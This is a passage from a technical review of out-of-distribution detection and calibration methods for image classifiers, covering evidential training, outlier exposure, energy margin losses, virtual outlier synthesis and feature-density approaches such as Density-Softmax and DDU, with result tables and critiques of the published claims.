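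The Dirichlet objective closely resembles the margin loss in its effect on energy, but less so in its effect on class probabilities. The margin loss does not penalise an outlier whose energy is high enough, whatever class probabilities the network predicts. The Dirichlet objective requires both high energy and a uniform prediction, because its target on outliers is a flat Dirichlet, whose parameters are all equal. The resemblance also depends on training with outliers, as prior networks do. Without outliers, the loss sets no target for inputs the training distribution never produces, so any rise in uncertainty on them comes from how the network generalises.

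Shen and colleagues supported the comparison with two experiments. When they replaced the Dirichlet loss with a squared error on the logarithms of the parameters, detection hardly changed. They also varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10. Smaller values improved detection, as one would expect if detection depends on a wide gap between the two energy levels.

Their detection results, measured by AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, include these:

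| Method | House numbers | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, squared error | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Evidential, log loss | 0.975 | 0.874 |
| Prior network, CIFAR-100 as outliers | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.896 |

The prior network did worst of these four, although it was the only one trained on real outliers. Shen and colleagues found that its performance was sensitive to the architecture and improved without batch normalisation. The comparison did not include an ordinary softmax classifier, so it cannot show whether a Dirichlet output helps.

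The proposed remedy, bootstrap distillation, trains 100 classifiers on random subsets of the data, then trains one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting uncertainty did shrink as the data grew, but the method requires 100 extra training runs.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They compared evidential training with the spread of predictions one would get by retraining on fresh datasets of the same size, and proved that evidential training does not in general reproduce that spread.

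This criticism applies only partly to the EPN, because its density term makes the strength depend on how common an input is. But density doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, so the EPN's uncertainty would not vanish with more data either. It is better read as a measure of how familiar an input is than of how well the data determine the answer.

### Responses since 2024

Researchers who replied in 2026 mostly accept the mathematics. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) recast evidential training as a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which the network's outputs act as counts of imaginary observations and $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of each observation. They agree that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data, but they argue that it instead measures distributional uncertainty, meaning the spread of the Dirichlet itself. They show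 that for large $\alpha_0$, the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities is about $(K-1)/(2\alpha_0)$, so the vacuity does track that spread.

This clarifies what the number means inside the model. The main objection still applies, because $\alpha_0$ on familiar inputs depends on a setting the user picks. Liu, Gao and colleagues report experimental results comparable to or better than those of existing evidential methods.

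Other work uses evidential training only as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results, accepts that the loss does not lead to a properly shaped distribution. It relies on an entropy term and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. If the useful behaviour depends on stopping before the optimum, how well the method works has to be tested on the task, because theorems about the optimum are of little help in predicting it.

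A third response replaces probability theory with possibility theory. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) starts with a possibility distribution over the network's parameters, converts it to one over predictions by taking the maximum where a Bayesian would average, and fits a Dirichlet-shaped function to the result. It reports that this performs competitively with or better than other methods that predict a distribution over class probabilities.

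Evidential training is also still used. The experiments in *probly* set $\lambda$ to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. Since $\lambda$ helps determine the strength that training pushes the network toward, vacuity values may not be comparable between the two datasets.

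## Experiments that train on collected or generated outliers

JEM and the Energy-Prior Network get their contrasting inputs from the classifier itself. A simpler approach is to train on images from outside the known classes and penalise the network for assigning them high confidence or low energy. On the standard detection benchmarks, this works far better than density training. It is harder to establish how far the benefit extends to outliers unlike those used in training.

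### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned trained classifiers with an added penalty, the cross-entropy between the prediction on each outlier and the uniform distribution. They weighted the penalty by 0.5 for image classifiers. The penalty's gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $p(k\mid x')-1/K$, so each step lowers the logits of classes more probable than $1/K$ and raises the others. Unlike the energy margin's gradient, this gradient stays nonzero until the prediction is uniform.

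The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, for small images and from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, for larger ones. The test outliers came from other datasets, such as textures, scenes and several kinds of noise. The table shows averages over these test sets, with softmax confidence as the score.

| Familiar data | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
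|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

False alarms here are familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers. The paper calls the false alarm rate FPR95, but its figures are not comparable with those from Liu and colleagues and most later work, which use the definition of FPR95 given earlier.

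Detection performance depends heavily on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Images from a generative network trained alongside the classifier raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning on real outliers then raised it to 0.972.

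The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, and going beyond fifty barely helped. Training with only 50,000 of the tiny images gave almost the same results as training with many more.

Outliers can also be too easy to recognise. In the text experiments, the network could satisfy the penalty by using superficial cues that separated the outlier sentences from the training text, without learning anything more general. Making the outlier text more like the training text improved detection significantly. However, giving more weight to difficult outliers made the network slightly worse at detecting noise.

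Outlier exposure also helps density models. PixelCNN++, a network that computes exact densities for images, gave house numbers higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on, so its AUROC for detecting them was 0.158. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that penalises the model unless an outlier's log density is lower than a training image's by a fixed margin, and the AUROC rose to 0.758. This training moves the output from an estimate of the training density alone towards a comparison between training images and outliers, which Li and colleagues argue detection needs.

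### Calibration on mixed data

To test calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar test images and counted every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. They applied temperature scaling to both the ordinary and the fine-tuned classifier, using held-out familiar images. The figures below are average gaps between confidence and accuracy, like the ECE but with about 100 predictions in every bin.

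| Familiar data | Temperature scaling only | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.0% | 4.8% |

The JEM studies lacked this kind of comparison with a baseline whose confidence had already been corrected on familiar data. Most of the improvement probably comes from lower confidence on the unfamiliar images. The experiment does not show whether calibration on familiar images improved, stayed the same or got slightly worse.

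The calibration error also depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the mixture, since the same overconfidence on fewer of them produces a smaller error. The published description, which gives equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, may be wrong. A ten-class softmax has a confidence of at least 0.1 on every unfamiliar image, and all of these images count as misclassified, so in an equal mixture they alone would push average confidence at least five points above accuracy. The total gap on house numbers could then be 2.4% only if the network were underconfident on familiar digits by more than five points, which is unlikely after temperature scaling. One unfamiliar image for every five familiar ones, the ratio in the paper's detection tests, would fit the figure better.

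Rescaling the confidence $c$ to $(c-1/K)/(1-1/K)$ removes the floor of $1/K$, so a uniform prediction gets a confidence of 0. This reduced the gap on house numbers from 2.4% to 1.0%.

Hendrycks and colleagues usually fine-tuned an existing classifier to save time, but training with outliers from the start worked better. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the false-alarm rate from 9.5% to 6.15% and the classification error from 5.27% to 4.26%. They also report better calibration, but the calibration errors they give, 9.50% and 6.15%, are the same as the false-alarm rates, which looks like a copying mistake.

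### Adding a target for familiar confidence

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a term for calibration on familiar data. Their method, OECC, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]+\lambda_1\Bigl(A_{\mathrm{tr}}-\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[\max_k p(k\mid x)\bigr]\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{x'}\sum_{k}\Bigl|\frac1K-p(k\mid x')\Bigr|$$

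where $A_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the network's accuracy on its training set and $x'$ runs over the outliers. The middle term pulls average confidence towards that accuracy. The last term replaces the cross-entropy of outlier exposure with the total absolute distance from uniform.

If the network has fitted its training images almost perfectly, the target is close to 1, so the middle term can do little to reduce overconfidence. A target based on held-out accuracy would be closer to the meaning of calibration.

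The new outlier term also differs from the old one in that it has little effect on the outliers where the network is most overconfident, at least until some other part of training lowers that confidence. If only the top class, with probability $p_1$, is above $1/K$, the distance is $2(p_1-1/K)$, and its gradient with respect to the top logit is $2p_1(1-p_1)$. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.999, this gradient is about 0.002, whereas the gradient under outlier exposure is 0.899.

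Even so, OECC improved detection. False alarms fell from 9.5% with outlier exposure to 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 38.5% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100. An ablation shows what the middle term contributed:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 false alarms | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 94.7% | 34.9% | 75.7% | 62.7% |
| With outlier term | 92.7% | 8.9% | 71.3% | 26.8% |
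| With both terms | 93.9% | 6.6% | 73.1% | 28.9% |

The term recovered some of the lost accuracy. The remaining loss, which Papadopoulos and colleagues call insignificant, is 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100, far more than the loss under ordinary outlier exposure.

They also plotted the ECE on 1,000 familiar test examples from CIFAR-100 and from a set of film reviews, and it fell in both cases. They compared OECC with an uncorrected classifier, so the result doesn't show whether OECC does better than temperature scaling. Because they varied both added terms together, the improvement may come from the outlier term.

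### The energy margin loss

The energy margin loss of Liu and colleagues replaces the uniform target with two energy thresholds:

$$\lambda\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[\max(0,E(x)-m_{\mathrm{in}})^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\max(0,m_{\mathrm{out}}-E(x'))^2\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The first term is zero when a training image's energy is at or below $m_{\mathrm{in}}$, and the second is zero when an outlier's energy is at or above $m_{\mathrm{out}}$. The paper's appendix lists $m_{\mathrm{in}}=-23$ for CIFAR-10 and $-27$ for CIFAR-100, with $m_{\mathrm{out}}=-5$ for both, which confirms that $m_{\mathrm{in}}$ is meant to be the lower threshold. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1.

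The ordinary classifier described earlier gave a CIFAR-10 image an energy of −11.19 and a house number an energy of −7.11. If fine-tuning started from these energies, the penalty before weighting would be $(-11.19+23)^2=139.5$ for the familiar image and $(-5+7.11)^2=4.5$ for the outlier. At first, then, the penalty would mostly push down the energy of familiar images.

Pushing down the energy of in-distribution inputs could harm calibration, because a gradient step that lowers the energy raises the top logit most, which sharpens the prediction. For a confident prediction to reach an energy of −23, its largest logit has to reach about 23. The network could keep its confidence unchanged by raising the other logits equally, but the loss does not require this. Liu and colleagues report detection scores and classification error but not calibration. Outliers can also satisfy their energy margin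 and still receive confident predictions.

The researchers also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference was stable during training but the energies themselves drifted, and the researchers found two fixed thresholds easier to train with.

In 2020, the detection results were the best on common benchmarks. These are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images:

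| Training and score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 51.04% | 5.16% | 80.41% | 24.04% |
| Ordinary, energy | 33.01% | 5.16% | 73.60% | 24.04% |
| Outlier exposure, softmax confidence | 8.53% | 5.32% | 58.10% | 24.30% |
| Energy margin loss, energy | 3.32% | 4.87% | 47.55% | 24.58% |

Classification error hardly changed, and fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor, whereas Piland and colleagues needed 85 hours to train a JEM model. Detection was also much better than JEM's. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for JEM's density.

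The average results make the advantage over outlier exposure look clearer than it is. On CIFAR-100, more than half of the advantage comes from the house-number images, where FPR95 fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. On the other five sets, it fell by about five points on average. Each model was trained only once. On three of the six sets (textures and two sets of resized scenes), an ordinary classifier scored by how far an image's features lie from the class averages did better than the energy-trained one.

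The comparison also changes both the training loss and the score. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found a better score than softmax confidence for networks trained with outlier exposure. Scoring by the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution lowered their false alarms on CIFAR-100 from 38.5% to 33.3% with no further training. Some of the energy method's lead may therefore come from using all the logits in the score.

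Which of the two methods does better can depend on the training schedule. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) compares them on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have a hundred times as many images as others. When each method fine-tuned an existing classifier, the energy loss had the lower FPR95, at 33.8% against 51.7% for outlier exposure. Outlier exposure had the lower FPR95 when each trained a network from scratch, at 34.7% against 40.9%. This fits Bitterwolf and colleagues' finding that such methods perform about equally well under matched training.

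All these experiments used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew in mid-2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. The creators asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies, but some kept using parts of it, including Choi and colleagues, who used a subset of 300,000 images in 2023. Anyone who replaces the dataset with another collection is testing a somewhat different method, because the results depend on the outliers.

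### Uneven outliers

The energy margin loss uses the same threshold for every outlier. Choi and colleagues noticed that a trained network assigns outliers to some known classes more often than others. For example, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene may label most pixels of pasted-in foreign objects as one of a few classes, such as road. Undetected outliers are most likely to turn up in these frequently predicted classes, so the researchers regularise those classes more strongly.

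Their method first runs the trained network on the outliers and records the share $P_k$ that it assigns to each class. Each outlier then gets a score

$$Z(x')=\sum_k p(k\mid x')\,P_k$$

which is high if the network puts the outlier in a class that attracts many others. The outlier part of the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[Z(x')\,\max(0,\,m_{\mathrm{out}}+\alpha Z(x')-E(x'))^2\bigr]$$

so a high score both raises the energy that the outlier has to reach and increases the weight of its penalty. (The published formula has the sign inside the maximum reversed, which would penalise outliers for having high energy.) A further setting, $\gamma$, controls how strongly the shares differ, by raising each $P_k$ to the power $\gamma$ and rescaling.

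Suppose $\alpha=10$, $m_{\mathrm{out}}=-5$ and $\gamma=1$. An outlier that the network confidently assigns to a class with 40% of all outliers has $Z=0.4$ and must reach an energy of −1. If the class has 2% of them, $Z=0.02$, the required energy is −4.8, and the weight is one twentieth of its value in the first case.

The benefit depends on how uneven the problem is:

| Task | FPR95, energy margin loss | FPR95, balanced loss |
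|---|---|---|
| Foreign objects in street scenes (Lost & Found test set) | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven classes | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 43.0% | 42.9% |

In the street-scene test, the balanced loss replaced the energy loss inside a larger method called PEBAL. On the ordinary CIFAR sets, where classes are equally common, the balanced loss made almost no difference.

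Reversing the weighting provides good evidence for the explanation. When Choi and colleagues regularised the rarer classes more strongly on the uneven CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose to 39.8% and classification accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.2%. They seem to have chosen the best $\gamma$ on the test sets they report, but every positive value they tried, from 0.1 to 1.25, beat the unbalanced loss.

### Generating outliers in feature space

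When no suitable collection of outliers exists, a method can generate its own. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the last-layer features of each class, with separate means and one shared covariance matrix. It then draws 10,000 samples from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier, repeating this throughout training as the features change.

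Virtual outliers lie close to the data. For a Gaussian in 128 dimensions, a typical sample is about 11.3 standard deviations from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 samples is at about 14.0, only 24% farther out. With the 1,024 features of a common object detector, the difference is about 8%. The outliers therefore mark a thin boundary around each class, and the network has to extrapolate to inputs far beyond it.

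The training loss is a logistic regression on the energy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\bigr]$$

Here $v$ is a virtual outlier and $\phi$ is a small network trained with the rest of the model. The loss is low when $\phi$'s output is large on outliers and small on familiar inputs, and the detector uses $\phi$ to score new inputs. This loss doesn't need the two thresholds, and Du and colleagues call it free of hyperparameters, but its overall weight and the rule for choosing virtual outliers still have to be set.

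The loss only requires that $\phi$ can separate the energies of outliers from those of in-distribution inputs. It does not strictly require outliers to have the higher energy, because $\phi$ can be any function that the small network can represent. No term acts directly on the class probabilities, so VOS does not ensure uncertain predictions any more than the margin loss does.

On CIFAR-10, VOS reduced the average FPR95 to 24.9%, from 33.0% for an ordinary classifier scored by energy. The energy margin loss, which uses real outliers, had reached 3.3% on the same six test sets. On this benchmark, generated features were a poor replacement for a large image collection, but VOS needs no outside data.

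The gap was smaller in object detection, where a network finds and labels each object in a photograph. With 20 everyday object types from the PASCAL VOC dataset as the familiar classes, Du and colleagues compared several sources of outliers:

| Source of outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, energy score | 0.837 |
| Blends of familiar objects | 0.612–0.640 |
| Noise added to familiar features | 0.680 |
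| Image regions the detector considers background | 0.635–0.773 |
| Images from a generative network | 0.837 |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 0.860 |
| Virtual outliers | 0.887 |
| Real images, with outlier exposure | 0.902 |

Training on pure noise gave nearly half the improvement that training on virtual outliers did, so modelling each class helped but accounts for only part of the improvement. Several other sources of outliers gave worse results than training without outliers, perhaps because their outliers are so close to familiar objects that the network has to treat similar features in opposite ways.

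The logistic loss was clearly better than the squared margins on a dataset of driving scenes, with an FPR95 of 44.3% against 54.3%. On PASCAL VOC, it had an FPR95 of 47.5% against 49.8%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 2.9 points between VOS runs. Assigning virtual outliers to an additional class, similar to what EOW-Softmax does with its own samples, gave worse results than the logistic loss on both datasets.

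### Generating outliers in image space

Later methods returned to generating whole images. Dream-OOD makes them with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on an enormous collection of web images. The classifier therefore benefits indirectly from outside data even if its developers collect no outliers.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (December 2024) gets its outliers much more easily, by applying simple transformations to the training images and treating the results as data from the edge of the distribution. It also replaces the margin loss with one derived from the idea of an energy barrier between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

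Outliers made by transforming images are ambiguous, because a transformed photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat. If the transformation resembles a change that will occur in use, raising the energy or uncertainty on these images may reduce accuracy under covariate shift. The noise experiment of Hendrycks and colleagues suggests the opposite risk when the transformation leaves an obvious trace, because the network can learn to recognise the trace alone.

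### Feature changes that the energy cannot register

Every energy-based method in this section computes energy from the logits, but the last layer, which produces them, can discard some of the information in the features. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, analysed the resulting blind spots in terms of the last layer's null space, the set of feature changes that the layer's weights map to zero.

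Take a classifier with three features and two classes, whose logits are

$$f=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}h$$

A familiar image with features $h=(3,1,2)$ has logits (5, 3). Adding $(2,2,-2)$ to the features gives $(5,3,0)$, which also has logits (5, 3), because the change to the third feature cancels the changes to the other two. Both feature vectors have energy −5.13 and confidence 0.88. Adding any multiple of $(1,1,-1)$, however large, leaves the logits unchanged, so an outlier can be very far from the familiar image in feature space and have exactly the same energy.

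When there are more features than classes, some directions in feature space always have no effect on the logits. With 128 features and ten classes, there are at least 118 such dimensions. Energy, softmax confidence and entropy are all computed from the logits, so none of them can detect changes along these directions.

Feature changes outside the null space can also have little effect. The smallest singular value of the weight matrix is the least amount by which it stretches such a change. It is 1 in the example, for changes along $(1,-1,0)$, and the largest singular value is $\sqrt3$, for changes along $(1,1,2)$. Isaac-Medina and colleagues therefore propose to

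- insert a linear layer that reduces the number of features before the last layer, which makes the last layer's null space smaller;
- add a penalty of $1/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value;
- or penalise the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest.

Inserting a linear layer cannot remove the original blind spots, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one matrix. With ten classes, that matrix still maps at least 118 of the 128 original dimensions to zero. The last layer's null space shrinks only because the new layer has already discarded those directions. Any improvement must come from how the rest of the network trains with the new layer in place, or from generating virtual outliers in a smaller space.

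Even if the last layer had no null space, some changes in the features would leave the energy unchanged, because the energy is a single number. For example, the logits (5, 3) and (3, 5) have the same energy. With ten classes, each energy value corresponds to a nine-dimensional surface of possible logits.

The results for VOS on CIFAR-10 fit this objection better than they fit the null-space explanation:

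| Features before the last layer | FPR95 without singular-value penalty | FPR95 with it |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (original) | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| 96 | 29.9% | 25.5% |
| 64 | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| 32 | 35.7% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 37.2% | 36.0% |

Ten features worked worst, even though the last layer then has no null space, which suggests that the null space is not the main problem. With ten features and no penalty on the smallest singular value, accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 89.6%. The penalty helped in every row. However, the network could reduce it by making all its last-layer weights larger, which would also make its predictions more confident. The paper does not report calibration.

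On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the pattern was different. Reducing the number of features from 512 to 100 lowered Dream-OOD's FPR95 from 40.0% to 35.6%. The version the paper presents as its best also used the singular-value penalty and scored 35.9%. The abstract gives 35.8%, and the "10.13% decrease" in the introduction is relative to the starting value, or about four percentage points. Without the feature reduction, the singular-value penalty raised FPR95 to 65.9%, perhaps because it disturbed an already trained last layer.

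These results come from a single random seed, and for the CIFAR experiments Isaac-Medina and colleagues report the best of several penalty weights. Some CIFAR-100 runs collapsed to guessing. Part of the reported gain may also reflect a weak baseline. In their own run, VOS had an average FPR95 of 33.3% over five test sets, barely better than the 34.1% that Liu and colleagues got on what appear to be the same sets by using energy with an ordinary classifier and no extra training.

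### Graphs and LiDAR

Other kinds of data have required changes to the method. In a graph, such as a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the inputs are nodes, and neighbouring nodes often come from the same distribution. GNNSafe (2023) therefore repeatedly replaces each node's energy with a weighted average of its own energy and the mean energy of its neighbours. If both weights are one half, a node with energy −9 whose neighbours average −3 gets a new energy of −6. A version trained with outliers adds the same two squared margins that Liu and colleagues used. The averaging helps when unfamiliar nodes are linked to each other, but it could hide a single unfamiliar node among familiar ones.

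LiDAR sensors, which many self-driving cars use, measure the surroundings as a cloud of points. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores each point by the gap between the energies of two groups of logits, one positive and one negative, rather than by a single energy. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change this gap, so the score doesn't depend on the overall energy level, which can vary from scene to scene. The method creates training outliers by disturbing parts of existing point clouds. The score still contrasts familiar with unfamiliar inputs, but it can no longer be read as a log density.

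### When training and test outliers are alike

Researchers usually remove test images from the outlier collection, but the two sets can still contain the same kinds of images. The creators of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 drew their images from 80 Million Tiny Images. If a network trains on the rest of that collection and then has to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, its training and test outliers come from the same source. Likewise, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Tiny-ImageNet classifier with outliers from ImageNet-22K, and its AUROC on other ImageNet classes rose from 0.728 to 0.979.

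Such results could arise because the network learned a tight description of its own classes, which would help with any outlier, or because it learned what the collected outliers look like. The second explanation is possible in theory because the optimum for both outlier exposure and the energy margin loss depends on $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)$, which compares the training data only with the collected outliers. The losses do not constrain the output where the training and outlier distributions both have zero probability.

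Some evidence suggests that this training generalises to other kinds of outliers. The only outliers used to train the house-number classifier were photographs of natural scenes and objects, yet its false alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. Letters look much more like digits than like the training outliers, so the drop on letters is hard to explain if the classifier only learned to recognise those outliers.

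But the gains were very small in two of the hardest tests. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar, outlier exposure raised the AUROC only from 0.754 to 0.757, even though the training outliers came from the same source as the test outliers. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene tested on 69 new kinds, the AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.631. In both cases the new classes look much like the known ones, and a varied collection of outliers mostly contains images that look like neither.

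## Experiments that estimate density in the network's features

Estimating density in the network's feature space doesn't require outliers for training. The estimate can also directly adjust the class probabilities, so that low density makes the prediction uncertain rather than only raising the energy.

### Density-Softmax

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, split the network into a feature extractor $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $z$, and a last layer $g$, which turns $z$ into logits. Training has three steps:

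1. Train both parts with cross-entropy plus the penalty $\lambda(\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert-1)^2$. The norm is the most by which $f$ stretches any small change to the image, and the penalty pulls it towards 1.
2. Freeze the extractor and fit a normalising flow to the training features. A normalising flow passes a simple distribution through invertible steps, so it gives exact densities. Divide its density by the highest value found on the training set.
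3. Retrain the last layer with its logits multiplied by this scaled density, $\tilde p(z)$.

The prediction for a new image is the softmax of $\tilde p(z)\,g(z)$. For an image with logits (4, 0, 0), it changes with the scaled density as follows:

| Scaled density | Logits after scaling | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | −4.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.427 | −1.25 |
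| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | −1.10 |

The top class stays the same at any positive density, but its lead shrinks.

The density is hard to scale. The network Bui and Liu used for CIFAR-10 has 640 features. If those features followed a Gaussian distribution, the density of a typical training image would be about $10^{-30}$ times the highest among 50,000 training images, and nearly every prediction would be uniform. The reported calibration rules that out, so either the real features are far from Gaussian or the implementation uses a gentler scale. The quantities in the published scaling algorithm are labeled as negative log-likelihoods, which suggests a gentler scale. If so, how quickly confidence falls with density is partly a design choice.

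Bui and Liu also prove that the method is "distance aware", meaning that uncertainty rises with the distance between an input's features and the training features. The proof models the density as a single one-dimensional Gaussian and defines distance as the average distance to all the training features. But trained classifiers usually form one cluster per class, and then a point with a higher density can also have a larger average distance. Suppose two equally common classes have features centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average distance to the training features is 3.4 at the centre of a cluster and 3.0 midway between the clusters, yet the density is 45 times higher at the centre. Density-Softmax would sensibly be less certain at the midpoint, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, nor does it cover distances between images.

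Another of their results states that the method cannot increase the ECE of a classifier that is overconfident in every bin. The proof does not account for confidence falling too far below accuracy. If accuracy is 0.90, lowering the confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 raises the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.30.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Bui and Liu trained on CIFAR-10, tested on the normal test images and corrupted versions of them, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The deep ensemble in the table averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

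| Method | ECE, normal images | ECE, corrupted images | Parameters | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.023 | 0.153 | 36.5 million | 518 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 | 0.087 | 146.0 million | 1,520 ms |
| Density-Softmax | 0.010 | 0.060 | 36.6 million | 521 ms |

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images the method had a similar advantage over the ensemble, 0.089 against 0.138, but on corrupted ImageNet photographs the advantage shrank to 0.042 against 0.047. On normal CIFAR-100 images the ensemble was better calibrated, at 0.021 against 0.038. The method takes longer to train than an ordinary classifier but less time than an ensemble.

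### Feature collapse

An extractor that maps unfamiliar images onto familiar features defeats any density estimate in that space. Researchers call this feature collapse. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the usual remedy as a two-sided limit on how the extractor changes distances:

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;d\bigl(f(x_1),f(x_2)\bigr)\;\le\;K_U\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

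The lower limit prevents collapse by keeping the features of different inputs apart. The upper limit keeps small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features.

Density-Softmax tries to enforce only the upper limit on how much the extractor stretches its inputs. Its penalty applies to the direction stretched most, so a network could satisfy it while flattening every other direction. Bui and Liu could not verify even the upper limit. The best bound they could compute on the stretch was 2.8 million with the penalty and 4.5 million without it.

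Spectral normalisation comes closer to limiting both how much a network shrinks distances and how much it stretches them. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which caps how much the layer can stretch distances. Each block in a residual network computes $x+g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c<1$, the block multiplies any distance by between $1-c$ and $1+c$, so it can't merge two distinct points. These limits loosen with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth or stretch it about 58-fold.

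The lower limit also cannot hold for all images, because any continuous function from the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image to 640 maps some different inputs to the same point. At best the limit holds for the images that matter, but the normalisation does not select those. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) leaves out an extra layer that would reduce the features to 25 dimensions, because that layer would make collapse more likely. It also extends the normalisation to batch normalisation layers, which can stretch distances too. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still discusses feature collapse as a challenge for methods that use a single network.

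### SNGP and DDU

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP replaces the last layer of a normalised residual network with an approximate Gaussian process, which gives each logit a variance as well as a mean. The variance grows with distance from the training features, and SNGP uses it to shrink the logits. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the variance as proportional to that distance, but with the original SNGP's kernel it levels off far from the data.

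Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special last layer is necessary. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the density as a separate score of how unfamiliar an input is. The softmax still gives the class probabilities, and their entropy measures label uncertainty.

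The table shows averages over 25 runs on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the AUROC for three sets of unfamiliar images.

| Method and score | ECE | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, entropy | 0.85% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.85% | 0.946 | 0.889 | 0.881 |
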